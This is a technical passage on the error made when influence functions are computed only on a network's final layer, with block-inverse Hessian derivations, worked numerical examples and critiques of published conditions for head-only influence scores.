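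The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property in question, and the results varied with the property, the model size and the Hessian approximation. The scores were also normalised to keep examples with large gradients from dominating, which discards information about the size of each effect. The results are evidence that influence scores can find relevant training data in a language model, but they don't test whether the scores predict how much the loss would change if one sentence were removed.

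## Computing the error made by leaving layers out

When a network's head and body train together, influence computed on a subset of parameters differs from influence computed on the full model. Kounavis and colleagues compare the two scores using a ratio that depends on the Hessian's eigenvectors. Inverting the Hessian one block at a time gives the difference between the scores directly, and shows which effects of the body the head can compensate for.

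### Inverting the Hessian by blocks

List the head's parameters first, so that H = [K A; Aᵀ B], with a semicolon between the two rows. If H is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, then K has an inverse and so does the matrix

S = B − AᵀK⁻¹A.

S is known as the Schur complement of K, a name that Emilie Haynsworth coined in 1968. *What Is the Schur Complement of a Matrix?* (2023) derives the four blocks of the inverse Hessian from it:

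- head with head: K⁻¹ + K⁻¹AS⁻¹AᵀK⁻¹
- head with body: −K⁻¹AS⁻¹
- body with head: −S⁻¹AᵀK⁻¹
- body with body: S⁻¹

Write the query gradient as (q₁, q₂) and the training gradient as (g₁, g₂), with the head's part first in each. Multiplying out gives

qᵀH⁻¹g = q₁ᵀK⁻¹g₁ + q₁ᵀK⁻¹AS⁻¹AᵀK⁻¹g₁ − q₁ᵀK⁻¹AS⁻¹g₂ − q₂ᵀS⁻¹AᵀK⁻¹g₁ + q₂ᵀS⁻¹g₂.

The first term is subset influence before dividing by n. The other four are the expansion of a single product. For any gradient v = (v₁, v₂), define the leftover gradient

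r(v) = v₂ − AᵀK⁻¹v₁.

Then

gap = (1/n) r(q)ᵀS⁻¹r(g).

The formula is exact. With damping, it still holds after adding δ to every diagonal entry of K and B.

### The head moves first, then the body

To first order, the formula describes retraining in two stages. In the first, the training example is removed and only the head is retrained, with the body held fixed. The head moves by K⁻¹g₁/n, which brings its own gradient back to zero. This move also changes the gradient of the training loss in the body's parameters, because the mixed block A couples the head and the body. The gradient that remains in the body is −r(g)/n, so r(g) is the part of the body's gradient that adjusting the head could not cancel.

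Now release the body. As it moves, the head keeps readjusting, and this makes the loss surface flatter than it would be for the body alone. Lall, in *Matrix facts*, shows why by completing the square. If the head moves by u and the body by v, the training loss rises by

½(uᵀKu + 2uᵀAv + vᵀBv).

For a given body move v, the best head move is u = −K⁻¹Av. Substituting it leaves ½vᵀSv, so S is the curvature that remains in the body once the head has readjusted. The gap is the product of the body's movement, S⁻¹r(g)/n, and the change in the query per unit of that movement, r(q), which includes the effect of the head's readjustment.

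Since S⁻¹ is a block of H⁻¹, the smallest eigenvalue of S lies between the smallest eigenvalues of H and B. Checking only B, the body's own block, can therefore miss a direction that is flat only because the head can compensate for the body's movement. The gap is large when r(q) and r(g) both have sizeable components along a flat direction of S. The gap is zero if either leftover gradient is zero.

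Finding the whole gap takes about as much computation as full-model influence, because S has as many rows as the body has parameters. The leftover gradients take much less. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector with K⁻¹g₁ in the head's positions and zeros in the body's gives AᵀK⁻¹g₁ in the body's positions, so each gradient requires only one Hessian-vector product.

With the Gauss–Newton matrix and damping δ, every eigenvalue of S is at least δ, which gives a bound:

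|gap| ≤ ‖r(q)‖ ‖r(g)‖ / (nδ).

This bound will often be much larger than the actual error, because it assumes that both leftover gradients lie entirely along the flattest possible direction. But if two subset scores differ by more than the sum of their bounds, leaving out the body can't have changed their order.

### What subset influence measures by itself

Subset influence is the first of the two stages, so it approximates refitting the head with the body frozen. For that refit, it is the complete influence function, and its only errors are those of influence functions in general.

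But the frozen body may have learned from the removed example. In the X-ray classifier, a mislabelled image could have changed which visual features the body extracts, and refitting the head would leave those features in place. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) has the same limitation where it refits linear heads on fixed features.

A last-layer score requires the head to be at a minimum, even when it is read only as the effect of retraining the head with the body frozen. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the final layer has usually not converged when training ends. For one family of last-layer methods, it relays a recommendation to freeze the other layers and continue training the last one until it converges. This makes the score a better estimate of the frozen-body effect but does not reduce the error from leaving the other layers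 out. The survey also warns that these methods can miss influence that is clearly visible in other layers.

A non-zero gap doesn't always mean that the restricted calculation is further from retraining. In *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023) estimate the effect of removing data by changing selected parameters and fixing the rest. Subset influence sets the head's gradient to zero and ignores the gradient left in the body, whereas their update minimizes the norm of the remaining gradient over all the parameters. The two updates coincide if there is no coupling or if r(g) is zero.

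They then bound the distance between the estimate and actual retraining. The bound has one term for the gradient left uncancelled and another that grows with the square of the update's length. A full-model update leaves no gradient uncancelled, but it can be very long if it follows a flat direction, and the linear approximation behind it gets worse with distance. The restricted update has the lower bound when its shorter length reduces the second term by more than the uncancelled gradient adds to the first. This compares upper bounds rather than errors, and it assumes that the loss curves upwards throughout the region containing the old and new parameters.

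Their experiments give the idea some support. On five image and text benchmarks for making a model forget chosen data, they updated only 10% of the parameters and kept accuracy up to 2.12 percentage points higher than methods based on ordinary influence functions. They selected parameters relevant to the data being removed, and selecting weakly related or low-curvature parameters did worse. This supports leaving out some parameters, but not keeping only the final layer.

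### Subset self-influence is never too high

Self-influence is an example's influence on its own loss, and people use it to look for memorised or mislabelled examples. Here q = g, so the gap becomes

(1/n) r(g)ᵀS⁻¹r(g).

S is positive definite whenever H is, so this can't be negative, and subset self-influence is never greater than full self-influence if both use the same damping. By the same argument, moving another layer from the body into the head never lowers the score.

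Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) prove the equivalent result for uncertainty estimates in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*. The Laplace approximation treats a trained network's parameters as normally distributed around their fitted values, with a covariance given by an inverse Hessian. The resulting prediction variance has the same form as self-influence, with the gradient of the prediction on both sides of the inverse Hessian. Raha and colleagues show that, averaged over inputs, using any subset of the parameters underestimates this variance, and adding parameters to the subset never increases the shortfall.

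*Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) also keeps a subset of the weights and fixes the others at their trained values. To preserve the size of the variance, it multiplies the prior precision, which acts like damping, by the fraction of weights in the subset. The lower damping raises the values computed on the subset, so the inequality no longer has to hold. Changing the damping can correct the typical size of the scores, but it can't restore information about r(g), which varies between examples, so the ranking can still be wrong.

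Leverage has the same mathematical form in least squares, so an example's leverage in the head is never greater than its leverage in the whole model. A head with 1,000 parameters and 100,000 training examples has an average leverage of at most 0.01, but the full network, treated as linear in its parameters, may be flexible enough to fit each example separately, with leverages close to 1. If the leverage check from the previous section finds low leverage in the head, that is reassuring about refitting the head but is little evidence about retraining the whole network.

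When the query and the training example differ, the gap can be positive or negative. Its size is still limited, because r(q)ᵀS⁻¹r(g) is an inner product. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed

√(r(q)ᵀS⁻¹r(q) · r(g)ᵀS⁻¹r(g)).

The second factor under the root is n times the training example's self-influence gap. So if including the body barely changes an example's self-influence, the gap in its influence on any query will also be small, unless the query's own factor is very large.

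### No coupling does not mean no gap

If A is zero, the head and body don't interact in the Hessian. The leftover gradients are then the body's ordinary gradients and S is B, so

gap = (1/n) q₂ᵀB⁻¹g₂.

This is the body's own influence, which can be large and disappears only if the product is zero. Evidence that the blocks between layers are small supports inverting each layer's block separately and adding the results, but not inverting one layer's block and discarding the others.

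Such evidence is also limited. Hong and colleagues cite analyses of networks with one hidden layer in which cross-entropy multiplies the blocks between units by factors of the form p(1 − p), where p is a predicted probability. These factors approach zero as the predictions become confident. With squared error, the blocks generally remain.

But the head's own curvature also contains p(1 − p), and the gap depends on A relative to K, through AᵀK⁻¹. If both shrink at the same rate, the coupling matters as much as before. A second result that Hong and colleagues cite is more relevant because it concerns the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks, which vanishes as the number of classes grows. The result might therefore apply to language models with large vocabularies. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation, so it doesn't establish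 that a deep trained network has little coupling.

### Agreement without eigenvector alignment

The two scores can also agree when the coupling is as strong as possible. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer predicts y as w·u·x, where w is the head and u is the body. We train it with squared error on the five examples from the previous section, four with input 1 and label 1 and one with input 2 and label 6. The best product w·u is 2, and we suppose that training stopped at w = 2 and u = 1.

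The prediction changes by ux per unit of w and by wx per unit of u. The mean squared input is 8/5 = 1.6, so the Gauss–Newton blocks are

K = 1.6 × 1² = 1.6, A = 1.6 × 1 × 2 = 3.2, B = 1.6 × 2² = 6.4.

Hence S = 6.4 − 3.2²/1.6 = 0. Raising w while lowering u can leave every prediction unchanged to first order, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along (2, −1), with the head's coordinate first. The Hessian therefore has no ordinary inverse, and we use the undamped pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. The only non-zero eigenvalue is 8, with eigenvector (1, 2)/√5.

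Take the influence of the fifth example on the loss at a test point with input 1 and label 1. The query gradient is (1, 2) and the training gradient is (−4, −8). Before dividing by n, the two scores are:

- subset influence: 1 × (−4)/1.6 = −2.5
- full-model influence: √5 × (−4√5)/8 = −2.5

Dividing by 5 gives −0.5, the same prediction as the one-parameter version of this model. The scores agree even though the non-flat eigenvector mixes both weights, with four fifths of its squared length in the body. Agreement therefore does not require eigenvector alignment, one of the conditions Kounavis and colleagues give for a good approximation.

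The omitted part of the Hessian, E, is zero in this example because it is proportional to the average of residual times input, which is zero at the minimum. If the model fitted all its training examples exactly, each example's contribution to E would be zero. Every training gradient would be zero too, but the two scores for adding a new example that the model fits badly would be nonzero and would still agree.

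The two influences no longer agree once damping is added. With δ = 1, subset influence becomes −4/2.6, or about −1.5, and full-model influence becomes −20/9, or about −2.2. The penalty on movement has a larger effect on the head when the whole change has to come from the head.

### The general condition in least squares

The scores agree in this example because the head can reproduce any first-order change in the predictions that the body can make. The same reasoning works for any network with one output and squared error. Let kⱼ be the derivatives of the output on example j with respect to the head's parameters, and let bⱼ be those with respect to the body's. The Gauss–Newton blocks are averages of their products:

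K = (1/n) Σⱼ kⱼkⱼᵀ, A = (1/n) Σⱼ kⱼbⱼᵀ, B = (1/n) Σⱼ bⱼbⱼᵀ.

K⁻¹A then contains the coefficients from a regression of the body's derivatives on the head's derivatives across the training set. The part of bⱼ that this regression fails to predict is

dⱼ = bⱼ − AᵀK⁻¹kⱼ.

The leftover gradient of a training example with residual eⱼ is −eⱼdⱼ, and S is the average of dⱼdⱼᵀ. A training example therefore contributes to the gap only if the model fits it imperfectly and the body affects the model's output on it in a way that the head can't reproduce.

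Suppose that for every small change to the body, some change to the head has the same effect on the outputs at all the training points and the query point. Then every dⱼ and the leftover gradient of the query are zero, and the two scores agree under the undamped pseudo-inverse. The condition has to include the query point because a very wide head may be able to reproduce any change on the training data and still extend it differently to a new input. For cross-entropy, the regression weights each example using the second derivatives of its loss, and the same conclusion holds for the Gauss–Newton matrix.

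When the head is a final linear layer, kⱼ is the vector of features that enter it. The head can reproduce a body move if the change in output is a linear function of those features. Some moves in real networks meet this condition. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 1.01 has the same effect as multiplying its outgoing weights by 1.01. Moves like this in the last hidden layer add nothing to the undamped gap. But the head usually can't use the existing features to reproduce a move that changes which images activate the unit.

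### Cook's local influence for some of the parameters

Statisticians had an equivalent of the gap formula long before anyone applied influence functions to neural networks. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, studied how far a fitted model moves when the observations' weights change slightly. Cook measured the movement as twice the drop in the original log-likelihood, and measured sensitivity by the curvature of this quantity at the original weights.

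Cook also considered the case where only some of the parameters are of interest. For each value of those parameters, the others take the values that maximise the likelihood. The curvature then depends on the full inverse Hessian minus a matrix that contains the inverse of the other parameters' own block and zeros elsewhere. Lemonte (2009), in *Influence diagnostics in Birnbaum–Saunders nonlinear regression models*, writes out this zero-padded matrix for a model of how long materials last before failing from fatigue.

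If the parameters of interest are those in the body and the rest are in the head, Cook's matrix is H⁻¹ minus K⁻¹ padded with zeros. Multiplying this matrix by a gradient on each side gives the gap between full-model and head-only influence. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood and only one observation's weight changes, Cook's curvature is exactly twice the gap in that observation's self-influence.

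"Influence on a subset of parameters" therefore has two meanings, because the other parameters readjust in Cook's version but stay fixed in subset influence. Cook's measure applied to the head would equal twice the amount by which full self-influence exceeds body-only self-influence. It would differ from head-only self-influence unless the head and body were uncoupled.

Cook works out the case of a single coefficient in linear regression. Let dᵢ be observation i's residual from regressing that coefficient's input variable on all the others. Changing the observation's weight has a large effect on the coefficient only if dᵢ and the model's residual eᵢ are both large. In the notation used here, a body with one parameter has a self-influence gap of eᵢ²dᵢ²/Σⱼdⱼ².

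These measures still describe small changes in an example's weight, whose effects can differ from those of deletion when the example has high leverage. Cook compares two observations that have the same effect on the fitted values when deleted. One has a leverage of 0.95 and a curvature of about 0.02, while the other has a leverage of 0.01 and a curvature of about 6.9. Even an exact value for the gap can therefore badly understate how much the body matters when one deletes a high-leverage example.

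### A numerical case

A model with one head parameter and one body parameter, where K = 4, A = 2 and B = 1.25, has S = 1.25 − 2²/4 = 0.25, so the coupling removes four fifths of the body's curvature. For any gradient v, r(v) = v₂ − 0.5v₁. The table gives each score before dividing by n. The last column gives the score with A set to zero, which is the sum of the separate influences of the head and body.

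| Query gradient | Training gradient | r(q) | r(g) | Subset influence | Gap | Full-model influence | Head plus body, A set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| (2, 1.5) | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 |
| (2, 1.5) | (2, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Subset influence is 1 in every row, while full-model influence ranges from −1 to 5. In the first row, the training example's loss has zero gradient in the body's parameter, yet leaving out the body reverses the sign of the score. Removing the example moves the head, which creates a gradient in the body, and the body then moves a long way because its remaining curvature is only 0.25. In the second row, both body gradients are non-zero, but the subset and full-model scores match because the head's adjustment exactly cancels the training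 example's gradient in the body. Including the body but ignoring the coupling gives a score of 2.2 in that row instead of the correct 1. The last row is a self-influence score, and the subset value is a fifth of the full one.

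## Testing eigenvalue dominance and eigenvector alignment

The exact gap takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know in advance when it is small. Kounavis and colleagues give two conditions for this. Eigenvalue dominance means that the largest eigenvalues of the inverse Hessian are those associated with the head. Eigenvector alignment means that the corresponding eigenvectors lie almost wholly in the head's coordinates.

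They support this with a theorem and a short argument, and report no experiment. The theorem is an exact identity, but the argument from it doesn't hold in general. A head can have much flatter directions than the body, with eigenvectors 99% inside its own coordinates, and still give an influence score eleven times too small.

### The theorem

Suppose the head has p₁ of the model's p parameters. Write the eigenvectors of the Hessian as the rows of a matrix Q, starting with the p₁ eigenvectors associated with the head, and split the columns into head and body coordinates:

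Q = [Q₁ α; β γ].

Q₁ and α hold the head and body coordinates of the head's eigenvectors, while β and γ hold the head and body coordinates of the body's eigenvectors. The diagonal matrices Λ₁ and Λ₂ contain the corresponding Hessian eigenvalues. Multiplying out H = QᵀΛQ gives the head's block of the Hessian:

K = Q₁ᵀΛ₁Q₁ + T₁, where T₁ = βᵀΛ₂β.

The inverse Hessian has the same eigenvectors, with Λ₁⁻¹ and Λ₂⁻¹ in place of Λ₁ and Λ₂. Theorem 1 combines the two expressions into a ratio:

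subset influence / full-model influence = q₁ᵀ(Q₁ᵀΛ₁Q₁ + T₁)⁻¹g₁ / (q₁ᵀQ₁ᵀΛ₁⁻¹Q₁g₁ + T₂).

T₂ contains the rest of the full-model score:

T₂ = q₁ᵀβᵀΛ₂⁻¹βg₁ + q₁ᵀFg₂ + q₂ᵀFᵀg₁ + q₂ᵀ(αᵀΛ₁⁻¹α + γᵀΛ₂⁻¹γ)g₂,

with F = Q₁ᵀΛ₁⁻¹α + βᵀΛ₂⁻¹γ. Its last term multiplies the body gradients of the query and the training example, so it is the only part that remains when both head gradients are zero.

After the proof, Kounavis and colleagues argue that if Λ₁⁻¹ has the dominant eigenvalues and Q₁ has the largest entries, then α, β, γ and Λ₂⁻¹ are negligible. T₁ and T₂ can then be negligible too, which brings the ratio close to one.

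Their definition of "negligible" is loose. They call an added term negligible if it changes the norm of some function's output by no more than some bound, but they don't choose the function, the norm or the bound for T₁ and T₂. The definition also ignores signs. Adding −2 to a score of 1 gives −1, which has the same absolute value, so the added term can count as negligible.

A later theorem in the same paper depends on this sign. According to the theorem, when the head is a single linear layer, a training example helps a query if their labels match and harms it if they differ. The proof assumes that subset and full-model influence have the same sign because T₁ and T₂ are negligible. Kounavis and colleagues leave testing the theorem's assumptions to future work.

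### The body's block cannot be negligible

The rows and columns of Q all have length one. Each body parameter's column consists of entries from α and γ, and the squares of these entries add up to one. If α is close to zero, γ must account for nearly all of that length. Good alignment therefore makes γ close to an orthogonal matrix, so γ is far from negligible.

The argument then depends on Λ₂⁻¹ making γᵀΛ₂⁻¹γ small. With perfect alignment, Λ₂⁻¹ is the inverse of the body's Hessian block, and the last term of T₂ is the body's influence. This influence is small compared with the head's only if the body's inverse eigenvalues are small enough to offset its gradients. Neither eigenvalue dominance nor eigenvector alignment limits the size of those gradients.

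### Stronger dominance requires closer alignment

Larger eigenvalues in the body make the head more dominant and, for fixed gradients, reduce the body's contributions to T₂, which contains inverse eigenvalues. But they also increase T₁, which contains the body's eigenvalues directly, unless β shrinks enough to compensate.

A model with one head parameter and one body parameter shows how close the alignment has to be. Let φ be the angle between the flat eigenvector and the head's axis, so the two eigenvectors are (cos φ, sin φ) and (−sin φ, cos φ). Then

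K = head eigenvalue × cos²φ + body eigenvalue × sin²φ.

The second term is T₁. It is small compared with the first when

tan²φ × (body eigenvalue / head eigenvalue) ≪ 1.

With one head parameter and one body parameter, the training loss can be pictured as a narrow valley that runs at a slight angle to the head's axis. If both parameters can move, the model can follow the valley floor a long way by changing the head a lot and the body a little. With the body frozen, the head can only move along its own axis and soon runs into the valley wall. The steeper the wall, the less the head can move, so influence computed on the head alone is too small.

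Suppose the head eigenvalue is 0.01 and φ is 0.1 radian, or about 5.7 degrees. At this angle, 99% of the flat eigenvector's squared length is in the head. Both gradients are (1, 0), so neither has a body component. The table gives both scores before dividing by n. The last column gives the largest angle at which subset influence is still at least 90% of the full-model value.

| Body eigenvalue | tan²φ × eigenvalue ratio | Subset influence | Full-model influence | Largest angle for 90% |
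|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 91.8 | 99.1 | 6.8° |
| 1 | 1.0 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 1.9° |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 99.0 | 0.6° |
| 100 | 101 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.2° |

Full-model influence barely changes because it comes almost entirely from the flat eigenvector. Subset influence falls from 93% of full-model influence to 1% as the head becomes more dominant. When the eigenvalue ratio is large, making the body a hundred times steeper requires an angle ten times smaller to keep the same accuracy. T₂ is at most 0.1 in every row, so T₁ causes almost all of the error.

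With more parameters, φ becomes the largest angle between the space spanned by the head's eigenvectors and the space of the head's coordinates. T₁ is small in every direction if tan²φ is much smaller than the smallest head eigenvalue divided by the largest body eigenvalue. This test is conservative because the body eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues may be better aligned than the rest.

This kind of error doesn't always change the ranking. In the two-parameter model, it reduces the score of every training example without a body gradient by the same factor. In a larger head, the factor can differ between directions. Suppose one training example depends on a head parameter that has no coupling to the body, so its subset score of 20 is correct. If another training example depends on a parameter like the one in the third row, its subset score is 9.1 and its full-model score is 99.0. Subset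 influence then ranks the two examples in the wrong order.

### The worst possible alignment

If nothing is known about alignment, the eigenvalues alone still limit this error for self-influence. Ghaemi, Kaleibary and Furuichi (2017), in *On reverses of the Golden-Thompson type inequalities*, quote a matrix form of a classical result called the Kantorovich inequality. Let m and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. When applied to an example with no body gradient, the inequality gives

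full-model self-influence ≤ (m + M)²/(4mM) × subset self-influence.

Full self-influence can be at most 25.5 times the subset value when the eigenvalues are 0.01 and 1, and at most about 250 times when they are 0.01 and 10. The two-parameter model reaches these limits when its eigenvectors are at 45 degrees to the axes.

Damping lowers the limit by raising m. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) estimates that the largest Gauss–Newton eigenvalue of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet is about 270. With the damping of 5 that its recommended settings assume, the limit is about 14. Even with damping that large, the eigenvalues alone can't rule out a subset score that is too small by a factor of 10.

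### Perfect alignment with large body gradients

The scores can also disagree when the alignment is perfect. Let the head and body eigenvalues be 0.01 and 1, with the eigenvectors exactly along the two axes. The head then has an inverse eigenvalue of 100, against 1 for the body. Suppose the query and training gradients are both 0.1 in the head and 2 in the body. Before dividing by n:

- subset influence: 0.1 × 0.1/0.01 = 1
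- full-model influence: 1 + 2 × 2/1 = 5

T₁ is zero, so the whole error comes from the last term of T₂. The body's inverse eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, but the product of its gradients is 400 times larger.

Gradients like these are not unusual. For cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton matrix is the average of ggᵀ when labels are sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, so the average squared slope along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. Eigenvalues of 0.01 and 1 therefore give typical slopes of 0.1 and 1. The head gradient in the example is typical, and the body gradient is twice the typical size.

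Each eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue contributes (uᵢ·g)²/λᵢ to self-influence, which therefore averages to λᵢ/λᵢ = 1. Flat directions have a larger multiplier but smaller gradients, and on average the two effects cancel. The same calculation with K gives an average subset self-influence of p₁. If a model has 100,000 parameters and no zero eigenvalues, the average self-influence computed on a 1,000-parameter head is 1% of the full model's. This holds whether or not the head has dominant inverse eigenvalues or aligned eigenvectors.

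The result assumes no damping and labels drawn from the model's predictions. Real training labels usually fit the model better than such draws, so gradients are smaller. The head's share stays the same if gradients shrink by the same factor in every direction. Damping changes the average contribution to λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ), which is close to one for eigenvalues well above δ and close to zero for those well below it. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) similarly interprets damping as removing some eigenvector components from the gradients. If the head's eigenvalues are the smallest in the model, damping reduces the head's average contribution more than the body's.

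Some indirect evidence suggests that language-model gradients have large components along steep directions. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* uses OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to compare ten sentences about history and science and a paraphrase of each. It compares every pair of sentences by the cosine similarity of their gradients and by a corresponding measure that includes the damped inverse Hessian.

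Unrelated sentences generally seemed more alike under plain gradient similarity than when the inverse Hessian was included. With the inverse Hessian, paraphrases were consistently closer to each other than to unrelated sentences. One explanation is that gradients from most sentences share large components along high-curvature directions, perhaps reflecting general features of language, and that dividing by the curvature shrinks these components. The test used only 20 sentences and did not measure individual eigenvectors or compare the head with the body.

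### A later theorem that restricts the body's gradients

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, give another justification for a head-only score, which they use to make a trained model forget chosen data. The score determines how strongly to unlearn each example. Their theorem replaces the conditions on eigenvalues and eigenvectors with three conditions on the Hessian blocks and gradients:

- K⁻¹ and B⁻¹ are of moderate size.
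- The coupling AB⁻¹Aᵀ is much smaller than 1.
- The body gradients of the query and the training example are much smaller than 1.

Under these conditions, the gap is at most a constant times

(1/n)(‖q₂‖ ‖B⁻¹Aᵀ‖ + ‖AB⁻¹‖ ‖g₂‖ + ‖q₂‖ ‖g₂‖ + ‖AB⁻¹Aᵀ‖).

This includes the restriction on body gradients that Theorem 1's argument lacks. But it bounds the absolute error, and the scores also contain the factor 1/n. Fan and colleagues conclude that the gap is much smaller than 1 and that the head-only score therefore preserves the main signal. With 50,000 training examples, the scores of 1 and 5 in the previous example become 0.00002 and 0.0001. Their difference is far below 1, but the first is still a fifth of the second. Making every gradient a hundred times smaller would satisfy the condition on body gradients and leave the ratio of the two scores unchanged.

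The coupling condition has a similar problem. In the earlier example with an angle of 0.1 radian and a body eigenvalue of 1, AB⁻¹Aᵀ is only about 0.0098 and the body gradients are zero, yet subset influence is only half the full-model value because K is only 0.020. The coupling has to be small relative to K, as a step in the proof also requires. The condition on K⁻¹ is meant to guarantee this by excluding very flat heads, but eigenvalue dominance favours those heads.

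Fan and colleagues justify the condition on body gradients by noting that the gradient is zero at a minimum, but this is true only of the average over the training set. Individual gradients can be large and cancel out. For example, a mislabelled X-ray that the model classifies differently from its label can have a large gradient even after training has converged. A well-fitted example may have a small body gradient, but its head gradient is usually small too.

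Their empirical result is more encouraging, with a Spearman correlation between classifier-only and full-model scores that averaged 0.992 over five random seeds. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary influence, because they computed the Hessian on the data to be forgotten rather than the whole training set, and their implementation uses a diagonal approximation, which removes all coupling. If the full-model scores used the same approximation, the comparison couldn't detect errors like those in the table above.

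Another of their results fits poorly with such a high correlation. When they used the scores to make an image classifier forget a class, the classifier kept a test accuracy of 92.31% with last-layer scores and 89.14% with scores from all layers. If the two sets of scores rank examples almost identically, something other than the ranking must explain most of the difference. Changing how they converted scores into weights altered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the size of the scores seems unlikely to explain it either.

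### Neither sufficient nor necessary

The examples show that eigenvalue dominance and eigenvector alignment are not sufficient, even together. In the two-parameter model, they are sufficient if three conditions hold. The head must be flatter than the body, and the product of tan²φ and the eigenvalue ratio must be much less than 1. For both the query and the training example, the squared gradient divided by the eigenvalue must also be much smaller for the body than for the head.

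With more parameters, the ratio can be far from one even when the error in every direction is small. Positive and negative terms can cancel, leaving a full-model score close to zero, and the ratio can then take almost any value. This is less of a problem for self-influence, whose terms are never negative. For other scores, it is better to compare the gap between the subset and full-model scores with the differences in score between the examples being ranked.

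The conditions aren't necessary for the scores to agree closely, either. Suppose the head and body eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.9, and both eigenvectors are at 45 degrees to the axes. Both conditions fail, because the head has the smaller inverse eigenvalue and only half of its eigenvector's squared length lies in the head's parameters. But for gradients of (1, 0), subset influence is 1 and full-model influence is 1.01. The scores can also agree exactly without alignment when the head can reproduce the body's effect on the outputs, as in the two-layer network from the previous section.

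### Weighting each direction by both gradients

A useful test has to take the gradients into account, because a flat direction matters only if both gradients have components along it.

Many networks have parameter directions along which no training example's output changes to first order. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, but the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with ten class outputs each, allow at most 500,000 independent output changes. The Gauss–Newton matrix therefore has more than 10 million zero eigenvalues. The head has only about 5,000 parameters, so it can't contain all of these flat directions, and eigenvalue dominance fails. But every training gradient has a zero component along them, so with damping they contribute nothing to the full-model score.

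The leftover gradients r(q) and r(g) from the previous section provide a more direct test, because they already account for everything the head can do by itself. S⁻¹ is the body's block of the inverse Hessian, so the gap is also a sum over eigenvectors:

gap = (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ·r(q))(wᵢ·r(g))/λᵢ,

where wᵢ contains the body coordinates of the eigenvector uᵢ. Each term is large only if the direction is flat enough relative to the two leftover gradients and has a sizeable part in the body. Applied to the earlier examples, the formula shows where the missing influence comes from (before dividing by n):

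| Example | Subset influence | Gap from the flat eigenvector | Gap from the steep eigenvector | Full-model influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle 0.1, body eigenvalue 1 | 50.3 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 99.0 |
| Angle 0.1, body eigenvalue 10 | 9.1 | 81.8 | 8.1 | 99.0 |
| Perfect alignment, body gradients of 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

In the second row, the flat eigenvector accounts for most of the gap, even though only 1% of its squared length is in the body. The steep eigenvector accounts for the whole gap in the third row. Checking only the flattest eigenvectors, or only how much of each eigenvector lies in the head, would miss one of these errors.

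To use the test on a trained network:

1. Choose the queries and training examples for which the ranking matters, such as the images just above and below the cutoff for review.
2. Compute their leftover gradients.
3. Compute as many eigenvectors of the full matrix as is practical, and add up their terms in the formula. The same eigenvectors work for every query and training example.
4. Compare the result with the differences between the subset scores.

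If damping is used, it has to be added to K when computing the leftover gradients and to every λᵢ in the sum. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, the missing eigenvectors can then add at most the product of the lengths of two remainders, divided by nδ. Each remainder is a leftover gradient, padded with zeros in the head's positions, minus its components along the eigenvectors already used. If that limit is larger than the differences between the scores, the test is inconclusive and needs more eigenvectors or a full-model calculation for those examples.

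## Finding which layers hold the flat directions

Checking how the flat directions divide between head and body requires the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, but standard methods find those with the largest first. Computing every eigenvector is feasible for a small network, but locating the flat directions in a large one requires indirect measurements and inference from the network's structure.

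### Why the steep directions come first

The usual tool is the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only Hessian-vector products. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, subtracts the components along the previous vectors, and repeats with the remainder. After m steps, this produces an m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate some of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Arnoldi iteration, which some influence methods use, extends the method to matrices that aren't symmetric.

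Each multiplication scales the component along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue. If two eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1, five multiplications increase the steep component relative to the flat one by a factor of ten billion. Lanczos therefore finds large, well-separated eigenvalues quickly. The eigenvalues of the flat directions lie close together near zero, and separating them takes far more steps.

Running Lanczos on the inverse Hessian finds the smallest eigenvalues first, but each step then requires solving a linear system, which is about as much work as computing influence for one query. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) uses a related algorithm, LOBPCG, which computes the smallest eigenvalues directly. LOBPCG's time and memory grow with the number of eigenvectors times the number of parameters. The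 ResNet-18 from the previous section has more than 10 million zero eigenvalues, and storing their eigenvectors would take about 440 terabytes.

Rounding errors also gradually make the Lanczos vectors, which should all be perpendicular, stop being so, and the algorithm then finds the same eigenvalue again. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) calls these duplicates "ghost" eigenvalues. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) prevents them by subtracting the components along all earlier vectors at every step, which requires keeping all those vectors in memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 100 vectors would take up 28 terabytes. Ghost eigenvalues limited *HessFormer* (2025), which estimates the spectrum of a DeepSeek model of that size, to ten steps, which can give the rough shape of a spectrum but not the detail near zero.

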